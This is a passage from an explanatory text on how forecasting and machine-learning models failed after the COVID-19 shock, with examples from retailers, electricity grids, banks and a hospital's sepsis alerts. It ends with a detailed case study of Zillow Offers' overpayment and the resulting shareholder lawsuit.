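Instacart later described another remedy. Its website offers an item only if the predicted chance that it is in stock exceeds a threshold. After a sudden change, the model needs many new observations before its predictions improve, but staff can raise the threshold immediately. Customers then see fewer items but are more likely to get the ones they order. The threshold works like an overlay on the model, and Instacart could set different thresholds for different retailers, places and types of product.

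Bol.com, a Dutch online retailer, took longer. Its forecasters struggled for months to produce any reasonable forecasts, according to Silva's *Forecasting demand at bol.com during the COVID-19 pandemic*. They then built an index that rated the severity of restrictions from 0 to 12 and added it to their models, which reduced the average error by up to 40% between March 2020 and January 2021. Part of this improvement may come from hindsight, because the team had tailored the index to how restrictions affected bol.com's sales. Managers could also use the index for planning, for example by requesting a forecast that assumed a particular month's restrictions would return.

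Most retailers turned to human judgement. On 31 March 2020, the software company SAP told retailers in *Forecast configuration guidelines to cope with hoarding and out of stocks* (2020) that their usual planning methods no longer worked and that they needed to intervene manually. Fildes and colleagues agree that judgement inevitably replaced models for many products at first, but they warn against abandoning all model-based forecasts too early, because a product's seasonal pattern may survive even when its sales level has changed.

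For toilet paper, a purchase limit agreed in advance might have helped more than any demand forecast, and it would not have depended on one. A team from McGill University, HEC Montréal and IVADO Labs analysed 15 million sales records from a large North American grocery chain, where sales of toilet paper, canned soup and household cleaners doubled or tripled from mid-March. Hansen's *How AI Can Tame Pandemic Panic Buying* reports the team's estimate that rationing toilet paper from 12 to 19 March would have let the chain serve nearly 57% more customers. The researchers made this estimate knowing when the panic began, information the chain lacked at the time. The team's detection software identified panic buying with 60% accuracy from the chain's own data, and with 85% accuracy once they added news articles, tweets and web searches. But most of the retailers they spoke to had been aware of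 the problem and had acted too late.

### Electricity forecasters knew the next day

Electricity is hard to store, so suppliers plan each day's production from a forecast of demand. If fast feedback were enough to correct a forecast, theirs should have recovered quickly.

Researchers at EDF, the main French electricity provider, studied demand forecasts in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020). They started with the kind of model EDF normally uses, which adds together separate effects for temperature, time of year, day of the week, and demand a day and a week earlier. They fitted it to data from 2012 to August 2019. Its average error rose from 1.39% before the lockdown to 4.83% in the first month of lockdown, and it kept forecasting too much demand.

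It did so even though it received the previous day's demand as an input. It used a fixed weight for each day of the week, based on years of data, so a Monday forecast, for example, allowed for the usual rise after Sunday. During the lockdown every day looked much like a Saturday, and that rise largely disappeared. The relationship between the day of the week and demand had changed, so the weights were wrong, and fresh inputs did not change them.

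The researchers' best single method updates the weights themselves. After each observation it applies

$$\text{new weights} = \text{old weights} + K \times (\text{actual demand} - \text{forecast})$$

where $K$ determines how much the latest error counts for each weight. The method, called a Kalman filter, resembles exponential smoothing, except that $K$ is larger when the weights are more uncertain. In one version the researchers told the filter that a break had occurred on 16 March, by making the weights highly uncertain on that date. The first errors of the lockdown then moved them a long way.

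| Method | Before lockdown | 16 March–15 April | 16 April–7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter, not told of the break | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter, told of the break | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Standard model adjusted with Italian data | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Standard model, every day treated as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Weighted combination of twelve forecasts | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

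With the best methods, errors took about a month to come close to normal. The standard model's errors were still more than twice their usual size in the second period. Telling the filter about the break cut its error in the first month by about a quarter. That information came from people who knew about the lockdown before it appeared in the data.

Italy had locked down a week earlier, so the researchers also transferred the changes in Italian demand to the French model. In the first two days, this cut the typical error from 3,005 megawatts to 1,984. Later, Italian demand recovered faster than French demand, and the adjusted forecasts became less accurate than the unadjusted ones.

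The Saturday forecast was poor by itself, but it was too low when the others were too high, so including it in the combination reduced the first month's error from 3.01% to 2.54%. In the second period, including it raised the error slightly, from 1.44% to 1.49%.

These tests were retrospective and used measured temperatures, where a real forecaster would have had a weather forecast. Obst and colleagues note that experts had to correct the model's forecasts during the lockdown.

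American grid operators had similar trouble. Invenia's *Impacts of statewide lockdowns on the United States power grid* (2020) compared their errors in late March and April with those of the previous three years. In the Midwest, the mid-Atlantic states and New York, operators forecast the usual surge in demand at about 6 a.m., when people normally get ready for work, but the surge was smaller. In the central plains, forecasts remained accurate until the week of 20 April, then were too high at every hour. A study cited in *Reaching new lows* put the average day-ahead error of PJM, the mid-Atlantic operator, at 3%, as large as any in recent years.

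Blagoy Borissov, forecasting manager at the Midwestern grid operator MISO, called forecasting "a cat-and-mouse game" in E&E News' *Power forecasters struggle to find grid's 'new normal'*. Weekday peaks had moved from 8 a.m. to nearly lunchtime, and demand kept changing from day to day, so the previous day's correction was often out of date.

Operators also had to separate the lockdown's effect on demand from the weather's, since a mild April reduces demand too. New York's operator did this with a backcast, running models fitted only to data up to February with the weather that actually followed (NYISO, 2020). This estimated what demand would have been without the pandemic, and the difference from actual demand measured the change that the weather did not explain. By June the operator was comparing the errors of its normal model with those of a separate COVID model, as Alonge and Edelson (2020)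 showed in *Forecasting and operation challenges under coronavirus conditions*.

The errors seem to have cost money without endangering supply. MISO, PJM and CAISO (2020), the Californian operator, saw no effect on reliability. In Italy, according to research cited in *Reaching new lows*, the cost of balancing supply and demand in real time doubled on average during the first lockdown. Unlike grocers with empty shelves, operators had spare power stations to call on, and lower demand left them with more capacity than usual.

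### What banks could see by August 2020

In August 2020 the Bank of England asked banks how the pandemic had affected their machine-learning models. Bruegel reports that the survey went to 26 banks, which together held roughly 90% of UK banking assets. About 35% of banks, perhaps nine, reported a negative effect on model performance (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020, *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*).

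The survey recorded only whether effects were positive or negative, and small or large, so it does not show how many loans the banks mispriced or how much they lost. Bholat and colleagues attribute the poorer performance mainly to big movements in unemployment and mortgage forbearance, which forced banks to recalibrate their traditional models too. They thought the crisis had caused both input drift and relationship change.

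The proportion of banks reporting trouble may have been low partly because August was only five months after the first lockdown, too early for most bad loans made in 2020 to have failed. Forbearance also hid the early signs. A borrower on a payment holiday misses no payments, so the records may show a reliable customer even if the borrower has lost their job. The bank's data arrive on time but don't measure the borrower's ability to repay, just as sales at a shop with empty shelves don't measure demand.

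Under the Bounce Back Loan scheme, an emergency programme for small businesses, the government guaranteed 100% of each loan, and banks lent without assessing whether borrowers were creditworthy. Some banks later used machine learning to look for the riskier loans among those they had already made.

The banks remained enthusiastic about machine learning. Half thought that machine learning and data science had become more important to their future operations, and none thought they had become less important. About 35% reported worse performance from their models, and the same proportion, though not necessarily the same banks, reported a greater appetite for risk in machine-learning projects. The Bank of England concluded in *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* that banks needed more continuous monitoring and validation, because one-off tests had not been enough.

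### The hospital that switched off its alerts

The University of Michigan's hospital used software from Epic Systems, a medical records supplier, to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) explains that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. In 2019 a patient with a fever was reasonably likely to have a bacterial infection, but in April 2020 the cause might well be COVID-19.

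Nurses reported that they were getting too many alerts. The hospital's clinical AI governing committee, which one of the letter's authors chaired, had the authority to turn the alerts off. It did so between three and four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked whether alert counts supported the nurses' complaints. They counted at most one alert per patient per day from the same software in four hospital groups, including Michigan's.

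| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after | Five weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | 6,536 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | 1,504 |
| Patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | 23% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. If all 953 alerts a day had come from patients who would still have been admitted, having fewer patients would have raised the proportion with an alert from 9% to 14%. The rest of the rise to 21% came from additional alerts, which left staff with 43% more to deal with each day.

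Wong and colleagues did not measure how many alerts were correct. COVID-19 patients were often gravely ill, and some of the extra alerts may have identified people who needed urgent care. The evidence shows a heavier burden on staff and a plausible reason for false alarms, but it does not establish that the model had become less accurate or that patients did better without it. Finlayson and colleagues, who were close to the decision, judged the alerts to be spurious.

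The committee was able to act without waiting for proof partly because the alerts only advised staff, who could still diagnose sepsis as before. A retailer that switches off its ordering software, by contrast, has to find people to place thousands of orders by hand. Michigan also had nurses who used the output every hour and a committee that would listen to them. At Instacart, engineers noticed a falling number, and at EDF, experts corrected the forecasts. In each case, someone who could see the errors either had the power to act or could reach someone who did.

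### A short shock and a lasting one look alike

By the summer of 2020, online sales were far above their old trend, and companies had to judge whether the increase would last. If it was temporary, a company that built for it would end up with idle warehouses, but if it was permanent, a company that did not build would lose customers to one that did.

A statistical alarm can establish that the average has moved, but not whether it will move back. Duration helps a little. Suppose a manager begins by thinking there is a 20% chance that a boom is permanent, and that a temporary boom has a 10% chance of ending in any month. A temporary boom then has a $0.9^{12}$, or 28%, chance of lasting a year. If sales are still high after a year, the chance that the boom is permanent becomes

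$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.28} \approx 47\%$$

After twelve good months, the manager should still think the boom is slightly more likely to end than to last. If the shops have been closed all year, the estimated chance that it will last should stay near 20%. People who cannot visit a shop will keep buying online whether or not they prefer it, so even a temporary boom would almost certainly have continued all year. Strong online sales in early 2021 were therefore weak evidence of what customers would do once shops reopened.

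*Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) tested longer-range forecasts of electricity demand in France and Germany. Demand fell suddenly in the spring of 2020 but stayed low only temporarily, and forecast errors for that period were high. The researchers then gave one model the actual lockdown dates, which no forecaster could have had in advance. The model estimated that lockdowns reduced demand by 5.6 gigawatts in France and 3.3 in Germany. Adding the dates made its French forecasts more accurate on average, but a different model without them was still more accurate.

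Fildes and colleagues treat the need to "distinguish the ephemeral from the persistent" as the key problem for retailers. In September 2021 they thought the shift to online shopping might well persist. They also asked whether office workers would come back, since even a small loss of commuters could make shops along their routes unprofitable. Zillow, which was buying homes to resell, faced the same problem with house prices in 2021.

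### Training on an abnormal year

Once the pandemic months were in the data, analysts had to decide how to treat them. A single week of panic buying, if left unmarked, would raise the seasonal forecast for the same week in later years. Suppose a model forecasts sales for a week in March by averaging the same week in the previous three years. If a shop sold 100 packs that week in 2018, 100 in 2019 and 300 during the panic in 2020, the forecast for 2021 is 167.

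Dropping all the older data avoids mixing the two periods but leaves a model little to learn from. Instacart's ten-day window is too short to capture a seasonal pattern and makes predictions noisier, which the company accepted in exchange for fresh data. The protests after the killing of George Floyd in May 2020 changed shopping patterns and store hours again, so a model trained only on April data would soon have been out of date too.

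Researchers working with fashion retailers tried to use data from both before and during the pandemic. One team, in *Forecasting Sales Profiles of Products in an Exceptional Context*, forecast 2020 sales as if nothing had happened, then used the forecast's error in the first few weeks of the crisis to correct the rest. *Machine learning-based sales forecasting during crises*, a study of a Turkish women's clothing retailer, argues for training on normal and crisis data together, since a model trained only on the pandemic may miss other patterns. The online furniture seller Wayfair overhauled its forecasting, as Alexandrov, Brooks and colleagues describe in *Forecasting Demand during COVID* (2021). Fildes and colleagues cite it as a successful combination of statistical models and executives' judgement.

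Fildes and colleagues suggest adding a variable that equals 1 in the affected weeks and 0 in all others:

$$\text{sales} = \text{normal pattern} + b \times \text{pandemic} + \text{noise}$$

The model then attributes the unusual sales to $b$ and leaves the seasonal pattern alone. To forecast next month's sales, someone must set the variable to 0 if they expect customers to return to their old habits, or to 1 if they don't. More variables can allow for different phases of the pandemic or different responses to promotions, but each needs its own future value. Retraining can estimate how large the change was, but a person still has to decide whether it will continue. Bol.com's forecasters made this choice openly by agreeing on future values of their severity index with the managers who used the forecasts.

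### Companies that built for a permanent boom

Three well-known companies made this choice with large sums of money, and executives at each have said enough to show that the commitment was their own decision.

Amazon's consumer business grew by 39% in 2020. In its first-quarter results for 2022, Amazon said this growth had led it to double, in 24 months, a fulfilment network that had taken 25 years to build. By then it had more space than it needed. Brian Olsavsky, the finance chief, told analysts that the company had built towards the high end of a very volatile range of possible demand. Executives made that choice, whatever software produced the range. Overcapacity and fixed costs spread over weaker sales added about $2 billion to Amazon's costs in the quarter compared with a year before.

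Building for the high end can be sensible. Suppose a missing unit of warehouse space costs a company three times as much, in lost orders and customers, as an idle one. The company keeps its expected cost lowest by building enough for 75% of the outcomes it considers possible, because

$$\frac{\text{cost of too little}}{\text{cost of too little} + \text{cost of too much}} = \frac{3}{3+1}$$

A company that builds enough space for the 75th percentile of its demand forecast will have spare space about three times in four, even if its forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Amazon's empty warehouses are therefore weak evidence that its forecast was wrong. They would be stronger evidence if demand had fallen outside the forecast range, or if the range had left out the possibility that customers would go back to shops.

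Peloton, which makes exercise bikes, had customers waiting months for deliveries while gyms were closed. In December 2020 it agreed to buy Precor, a rival with American factories, for $420 million, and in May 2021 it announced a $400 million factory in Ohio. On 8 February 2022 it abandoned the Ohio factory and announced about 2,800 job cuts, and its co-founder John Foley stepped down as chief executive. Foley told investors that Peloton had expanded too quickly and accepted responsibility. The boom also looked larger than it was because some people who bought a bike in 2020 would otherwise have bought one in 2021 or 2022, and since a bike lasts for years, they did not need another.

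On 26 July 2022, Shopify, which provides software for online shops, announced that it was cutting about 10% of its workforce. In a letter to staff, its chief executive, Tobi Lütke, wrote that the company had bet that the share of shopping done online would permanently jump ahead by five or even ten years, and had hired to match. He said the bet had been his call and that he had got it wrong.

Lütke added that online shopping's share had returned to roughly its pre-pandemic trend. Cisco, the mortgage lenders and the rating agencies lost by relying on the past for too long, but Shopify would have done better to extend its old trend line and ignore everything that had happened since March 2020.

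## Zillow Offers, 2018–2021, and the lawsuit that followed

Zillow runs the most visited property website in the United States. In 2018 it started Zillow Offers, a business that bought homes to repair and resell. House prices rose quickly during the pandemic, and by early 2021 Zillow's forecasts were too low for it to buy as many homes as it had planned. It raised its offers, and between July and September it bought 9,680 homes, about five times as many as between January and March. On 2 November, while national house prices were still rising, Zillow announced that it was closing the business because it had paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for.

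The fullest public account of how this happened is the *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), filed by shareholders who sued Zillow. It draws on the company's statements, press reports and interviews with five unnamed former employees. The shareholders' lawyers wrote it to win a case, and no court has ruled on whether its account of Zillow's internal decisions is true.

### How Zillow set an offer

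Zillow started with the Zestimate, its software's estimate of a home's current value. Pricing staff adjusted that figure, and other models estimated how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. The resulting expected resale price became Zillow's initial offer. If the owner was interested, Zillow sent someone to inspect the home and subtracted the cost of repairs from the offer. The owner could then choose a closing date between 7 and 90 days away.

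In February 2021 Zillow automated more of this process by making the Zestimate the initial offer in some markets. By June the arrangement covered about 900,000 homes. The final offer still depended on an inspection.

Rich Barton, the chief executive, later explained that the business depended on forecasting prices three to six months ahead. Suppose a home is worth $300,000 today and Zillow will resell it in four months. Zillow forecasts a 1% rise in prices, so it bases its offer on a sale at $303,000. Prices rise by 6% instead, and the home sells for $318,000, which is $15,000 more than planned, or about 470 basis points of the sale price. But a rival that forecast the 6% rise could have offered the owner $15,000 more, so the same error also makes Zillow lose homes it wanted to buy.

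If Zillow then comes to expect a 6% rise and prices rise only 1%, it loses $15,000 on a home that has gained value since the offer. A company in this business can lose money in a rising market if prices rise more slowly than it forecast.

Zillow charged sellers a fee and hoped to sell mortgages and title insurance to its buyers and sellers, but it planned to make little from the resale. "We're not targeting making money on the transaction itself," Barton told investors in February 2021. With such thin margins, Zillow needed a very large number of transactions. In 2019 Barton had set a target of 5,000 homes a month and $20 billion in annual revenue within five years, and had described the business as a race to get big. Opendoor, which had started buying homes in 2014, was well ahead.

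### A guardrail broken on the profitable side

Zillow aimed to keep its average return on the homes it sold, before interest, between -2% and 2%, which is a loss or gain of up to $6,000 on a $300,000 home. According to the Wall Street Journal, Zillow wanted to make no more than 2% so that owners would not feel they had received a low offer, which could discourage future sellers.

The figures below come from the complaint. The last return is Barton's November estimate of what Zillow would lose on the homes it still held.

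| | Oct–Dec 2020 | Jan–Mar 2021 | Apr–Jun 2021 | Jul–Sep 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return on homes sold, basis points | 668 | 549 | 576 | −500 to −700 expected on homes held |
| Homes bought | 1,789 | 1,856 | 3,805 | 9,680 |
| Homes held at the end | 1,531 | 1,422 | 3,142 | about 9,700 |

Zillow's return was more than three times the upper limit at the end of 2020 and nearly three times in each of the next two quarters. Lower costs explained part of the high return, but Allen Parker, the finance chief, acknowledged each time that rising house prices had also contributed. In May 2021 he told investors that purchases were "not quite at the pace we planned" and that Zillow was refining its models to catch up with the market. He counted the fall in the return from 668 to 549 basis points as progress.

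Outside analysts mostly welcomed the high returns. Deutsche Bank raised its valuation of the business in February because Zillow had become profitable on each home much sooner than expected. But the business as a whole was still losing money. Zillow Group (2021) reported a pre-tax loss of $539 million in its Homes segment for the nine months to September, including $422 million in the last three. The segment had therefore lost about $118 million in the first half of the year, when returns on individual homes were far above target. Reducing those returns towards zero would make sense only if Zillow sold many more homes.

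At monthly planning meetings in early 2021, managers concluded that Zillow was "under-modeling" price growth, making too much on each home and gaining too little market share, according to a former data scientist whose team forecast how many homes the company would buy. If his account is right, they did respond to the breach of the guardrail, and in the right direction.

The guardrail was much worse at revealing offers that were too high. Zillow calculated the return only on homes it had sold, so these offers would affect the figure months later. About two thirds of the homes it sold between April and June had been in stock since March or earlier, assuming it sold its oldest homes first. The return of 576 basis points that it published on 5 August mostly reflected decisions it had made before it raised its offers. By then it was buying homes at more than twice the second quarter's rate.

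### Checking accuracy on the homes it did not buy

Zillow could check its offers faster by comparing them with the prices received by the many owners who asked for an offer, refused it and sold their home in the usual way. In February 2021 Stan Humphries, its chief analytics officer, said on Bloomberg television that these prices differed from Zillow's offers by less than 1%. Two weeks later Jeremy Wacksman, the chief operating officer, called the offers and sale prices "virtually the same".

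This check can mislead because owners know things about their homes that are missing from a model's data. Suppose Zillow values two homes at $300,000 each. One has a damp basement and is worth $285,000, while the other has a fine view and is worth $315,000, so Zillow's valuation is right on average. The first owner accepts $300,000, and Zillow loses $15,000 when it resells. The second refuses and sells for $315,000. If Zillow compared its offers only with sales by owners who refused, it would conclude that it had offered 5% too little.

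The second owner's sale price would have matched Zillow's offer exactly only if Zillow had offered $315,000 for both homes, and it would then have lost $30,000 on the first. Zillow's refused offers can therefore appear perfectly accurate even when it loses a lot of money on the homes it buys.

The next table extends the example to five homes that look identical to the model but are worth $270,000, $285,000, $300,000, $315,000 and $330,000. Each owner accepts any offer at or above the home's value.

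| Zillow's offer | Owners who accept | Average value of homes bought | Loss per home | Average sale price of homes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $285,000 | 2 of 5 | $277,500 | $7,500 | $315,000 |
| $300,000 | 3 of 5 | $285,000 | $15,000 | $322,500 |
| $315,000 | 4 of 5 | $292,500 | $22,500 | $330,000 |

Raising the offer from $300,000 to $315,000 increases purchases by a third and doubles the total loss, from $45,000 to $90,000. Every row shows a loss, but the refused homes also sell for more than the offer in every row, so a manager who relied on the check would keep raising offers.

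Real owners are less calculating. Some refuse an offer because they dislike the fee or decide not to rush. If refusals had nothing to do with a home's value, the check would be sound. Many owners will accept less than their home is worth to avoid months of viewings, and that discount can cover an instant buyer's losses on homes with damp basements. But owners have less reason to accept a discount when any home sells within days, as many did in 2021.

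The check also compared Zillow's estimates with prices from the wrong date. An owner who refused Zillow's offer could list the home immediately, whereas Zillow had to wait for closing, repairs and a buyer. The comparison therefore measured mainly how well Zillow knew current values. This may be why Humphries could report an error below 1% in the same month that Zillow announced returns of 668 basis points on the homes it had resold. Zillow's estimates of current prices could have been good while its forecasts of price growth were too low.

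The same selection can operate between cities. If price growth slows in Phoenix and the model has not caught up, owners there receive unusually generous offers and accept more of them, so Zillow buys most heavily where it most overestimates prices. On 31 October 2021, KeyBanc analysts found that 66% of Zillow's listed homes were on sale for less than it had paid. The share was 93% in Phoenix and 94% in San Diego. Selection would produce this pattern, though Zillow might also have misjudged those cities for other reasons.

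### Project Ketchup

In spring 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal, Zillow's managers held a tense online meeting about how few homes the company was buying. "This is code red," said Joshua Swift, a senior vice-president. The company began Project Ketchup, a name employees understood as a pun on catching up with Opendoor.

The shareholders allege that Zillow then added overlays to its offers. The Journal reported that the system automatically raised the prices analysts suggested, and that one addition, the "gross pricing overlay", could add as much as 7%. Bloomberg described a process called offer calibration that sometimes added tens of thousands of dollars.

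The former data scientist gave the most specific figures. He believed the first overlay was added around the end of May and raised offers by about 400 basis points on average across the country. He estimated that later additions brought the average increase to 700 to 800 basis points by July.

By a rough calculation, the first of these overlays was about the right size. Subtracting 400 basis points from a return of 576 leaves 176, just inside the guardrail. Subtracting 700 to 800 leaves a loss of 124 to 224, before any slowdown in prices. The smaller loss is inside the guardrail and the larger is just below its lower limit. If his figures are right, Zillow was offering sellers more than its entire recent profit. The calculation assumes that nothing else changed, but in June Zillow also launched a new version of the Zestimate, designed to react faster to the market. If it reduced the model's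 lag, overlays meant to make up for that lag would have corrected the same error twice.

A former acquisitions analyst in the western United States said he would enter a home's details in a spreadsheet and work out a price, and the spreadsheet would then add an amount he could not change. At first this applied to about 10% of offers and was around $10,000. By September it applied to 90% of offers. The system added $75,000 to one home he had priced at $800,000, and he recalled an addition of $100,000 on another.

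Analysts complained to the machine-learning team on Slack, but the team was "completely adamant" that the software was working as it should, he recalled. When the data scientist asked his superior whether the company was worried about overpaying, he learned that it was willing to take more risk. A renovations manager in the Southeast remembered regional managers saying openly that Zillow was deliberately overpaying at its leaders' direction.

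These accounts agree on the direction of the change but differ on the details. The analyst remembered additions from March, two months before the data scientist's first overlay. The Journal's 7% was a maximum for one kind of addition, while the data scientist's 700 to 800 basis points was an average for all kinds combined. The analyst also had a personal interest, because Zillow judged him on the accuracy of his valuations and the additions hurt his record. When he reviewed homes that had failed to sell within 60 or 90 days, he always concluded that they would have sold at his price. But those reviews excluded the homes that had sold, where the addition might have been justified.

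Zillow certainly made some such additions. In its appeal, it argued about when it had first revealed its "manual overlays", according to a ruling reprinted in the *Appendix* to its Supreme Court petition. Their purpose is less clear. The analyst believed that they adjusted for where the machine-learning team expected prices to be in 60 to 90 days, although he could not give a specific basis for this belief. If he was right, the overlay was itself a forecast, and software was overriding the human analysts. The data scientist said that management had decided to bid more aggressively. Both accounts could be true if managers chose how aggressively to bid and a model spread the increase across homes.

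If Zillow's additions were forecasts, the case differs from that of the rating agency, where people overrode the software to make AAA slices larger than the model's results supported. Zillow's error would be closer to that of a smoothing formula that gives too much weight to recent data and so projects a temporary burst of growth as a lasting one.

### What Zillow's managers could see

Zillow had plenty of current data. The data scientist's team updated a dashboard called Goals Pacing every day, and executives could consult it. It tracked requests for offers, offers made, offers accepted and homes purchased, along with the accuracy of the team's forecasts of these numbers. By these measures, Zillow Offers did very well in the summer of 2021.

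In August Zillow announced that it was "back on track". Parker told investors that better pricing models had produced rapid gains in the share of owners who accepted offers. But a rising acceptance rate can mean either that a company has stopped offering too little or that it has started offering too much. Determining which had happened required comparing the contract prices with likely resale prices.

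Problems with repairs were easier to see. The shareholders allege that, to make its offers more attractive, Zillow deducted less for renovations, did less work and paid contractors about 20% less. One manager saw average spending in his markets fall from between $8,000 and $10,000 a home to about $4,500. A contractor in southern California told Business Insider that a rival paid $2.25 a foot for painting and Zillow paid $1.35. Contractors began to turn Zillow down just as it needed them for many more homes.

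In one southeastern market, the renovations manager usually had about 300 homes under repair. By June 2021 he had about 700 waiting, and by September about 1,000. Another manager recalled a call in July or August when employees asked Barton about the backlog and he mentioned slowing or stopping purchases to clear it.

Business Insider reported that Zillow told staff it cost $225 a day to hold a home, so a 30-day delay would cost $6,750, more than the guardrail allowed Zillow to lose on a $300,000 home. Delays also made the forecasts worse. If Zillow priced a home for resale in three months and sold it in five, it was relying on two months of price growth that its model hadn't forecast. Zillow later said that longer holding times left it more exposed to changes in the market, and gave this as one of its reasons for closing Zillow Offers.

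### From record purchases to closure

On 4 October 2021, analysts at RBC Capital Markets warned that Zillow had probably paid too much for many homes in Phoenix. They had looked at how often it was cutting the asking prices of homes it had listed there. These cuts were public and could reveal overpayment sooner than the returns on completed sales could.

Two weeks later Zillow announced that it would not sign any new contracts to buy homes for the rest of the year. It blamed a backlog in renovations and limited capacity, and did not mention that it had overpaid. On 1 November Bloomberg reported that Zillow was trying to sell about 7,000 homes to investors for $2.8 billion, or about $400,000 each.

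The next day Zillow announced the closure and plans to cut about 25% of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million, or about $31,000 for each home it had bought between July and September. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mostly on homes it had yet to buy. Zillow had stopped making offers, but owners who had already signed contracts could choose a closing date months away, so it bought another 8,594 homes in the last quarter of the year. Like Cisco with its component orders, Zillow had committed to large purchases on top of the stock it already held.

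Zillow's Class C shares, the more heavily traded of its two listed classes, closed at $103.63 on 29 October and at $65.47 on 3 November.

### A bad forecast or a deliberate overpayment

Barton blamed the difficulty of forecasting. "We've determined the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated," he said in the announcement. He added that continuing to expand would make the company's earnings and balance sheet too volatile. On a call that day, he told investors that Zillow could not predict prices accurately enough to make Zillow Offers a safe business. The shareholders blame the overlays, which Barton did not mention in his explanation.

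The size of the reversal gives a rough idea of how much each cause might explain. Between the second quarter and November, Zillow went from a return of 576 basis points on the homes it was selling to an expected loss of 500 to 700 basis points on those it held, a swing of roughly 1,080 to 1,280. If the overlays added 700 to 800 basis points, they account for between just over half and three quarters of the swing. Slower price growth, repair delays and the selection of overvalued homes would have to explain the rest. This estimate depends heavily on one former employee's memory.

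It also does not settle whether Barton was wrong. If managers added 7% because they expected prices to keep climbing as they had in the spring, the overlay was a forecast that failed, as Barton's explanation implies. If they added it to meet a purchase target, whatever they expected prices to do, the problem was more that they didn't use the forecast than that it failed. The former employees' accounts contain evidence for both motives, and a manager under pressure to buy more homes may find an optimistic forecast easier to believe.

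Zillow could use its own records to test the two explanations by comparing each home's price before any overlay with the price at which Zillow sold it. If the original prices were close to the sale prices, the model was adequate and the overlays caused most of the losses. If the original prices were already far too high, Barton's account becomes much stronger. Zillow has not published such a comparison.

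Part of Barton's explanation holds up in either case. Without the overlays, Zillow had been making a good profit on each home but buying fewer than 700 a month, and its target was 5,000. To buy that many, it had to offer close to the price it expected each home to sell for several months later, so overestimating that price by a few per cent would cause a loss.

### Opendoor and the economics of instant buying

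Opendoor faced the same housing market with different managers and models. It bought about 15,000 homes between July and September 2021, more than Zillow did, and reported a net loss of $57 million for the quarter, while Zillow's Homes segment lost $422 million before tax. A slowdown that hit all instant buyers equally cannot explain this gap, which supports the shareholders' view that something Zillow did made its losses much worse. However, Opendoor had several more years of experience and may have chosen different homes.

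Opendoor also got into serious trouble in 2022, when American mortgage rates rose from about 3% to about 7% and home prices fell in many of the cities where it operated. The company wrote down its homes by $573 million in the third quarter and lost about $1.4 billion over the year. Barton had left a business that could lose that much even without a program like Project Ketchup. If Zillow had stayed and reached its target of 5,000 homes a month, it would have entered 2022 with far more homes at risk.

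Economists had already identified a more basic problem with the business. *Why Is Intermediating Houses So Difficult?*, a December 2020 working paper by Greg Buchak, Gregor Matvos, Tomasz Piskorski and Amit Seru, examined the companies' purchases and resales. The prices the companies paid closely matched a simple formula based on a home's recorded features, as one would expect from automated valuation. The companies earned a spread of about 5% between purchase and resale prices and concentrated on markets where homes sold quickly and were easy to value.

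Buchak and colleagues explain this choice by a tradeoff between speed and information. An instant buyer is useful to owners because it pays quickly, but a quick valuation misses features that take time to discover, and owners of homes with hidden faults are the most eager to accept. A slower valuation would catch more of these faults but lose the speed advantage over an ordinary sale. According to their model, instant buying is profitable only for homes that are easy to value and quick to resell, and the owners of these homes need it least.

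Their argument implies that rapid growth should make an instant buyer's valuations worse, because the company runs out of the easiest homes and moves on to ones its model values less accurately. The company causes this input drift itself. In June 2021 Zillow expected its new Zestimate to increase the number of homes eligible for an automatic cash offer by about 30%. It attributed the expansion to better accuracy, but a model that is more accurate on average can still do poorly on the newly eligible homes.

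The economists argue that better software would help only up to a point, because a company also has to resell the home. When buyers are scarce, even a perfectly valued home can sit empty and run up costs.

### The lawsuit

The first shareholders sued on 16 November 2021, two weeks after the closure. They claimed that executives had misled investors between 5 August and 2 November. According to the suit, executives credited record purchases to better pricing models and strong demand when the overlays were responsible, and described savings on renovations as "durable". The shareholders alleged misleading statements because running a business badly is not in itself fraud.

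Judge Thomas Zilly let the case go ahead in December 2022 on all but one of the disputed statements, according to *zillow group inc*, a case summary by Kessler Topaz, one of the shareholders' law firms. The shareholders filed an amended complaint in August 2024, which Zilly noted did not substantively change their claims. A week later he certified the case as a class action, which allowed them to sue as a group. His order's description of Project Ketchup and the overlays comes from the 2022 complaint, and he made no finding that it is true.

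Zillow appealed against the certification. American courts presume that people who buy shares rely on the market price, and that the price reflects what a company has told the public. A company can rebut this by showing that its statements did not affect the price. Zillow argued that it had first revealed the manual overlays on 9 and 17 November 2021, after the period in the lawsuit had ended, so news of them could not have caused the earlier falls in its share price.

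On 26 September 2025 three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected the argument. They held that Zillow's announcements in October and November had revealed enough about its pricing problems to match the earlier statements, even without mentioning overlays. The judges wrote that those earlier statements "may have obscured how Zillow's pricing model misfired". The court refused a rehearing in January 2026, and on 5 October the Supreme Court declined to take the case (Wolfe, 2026, *US Supreme Court won’t hear Zillow’s bid to escape investor class action*).

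These appeals all concerned whether shareholders could sue together. The courts did not decide whether Zillow's statements were false, whether executives knew they were false, or whether they caused the shareholders' losses. The courts also did not decide how much the overlays had added to offers or why Zillow used them. Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* listed a September 2027 trial, at which a jury might have heard evidence on these questions.

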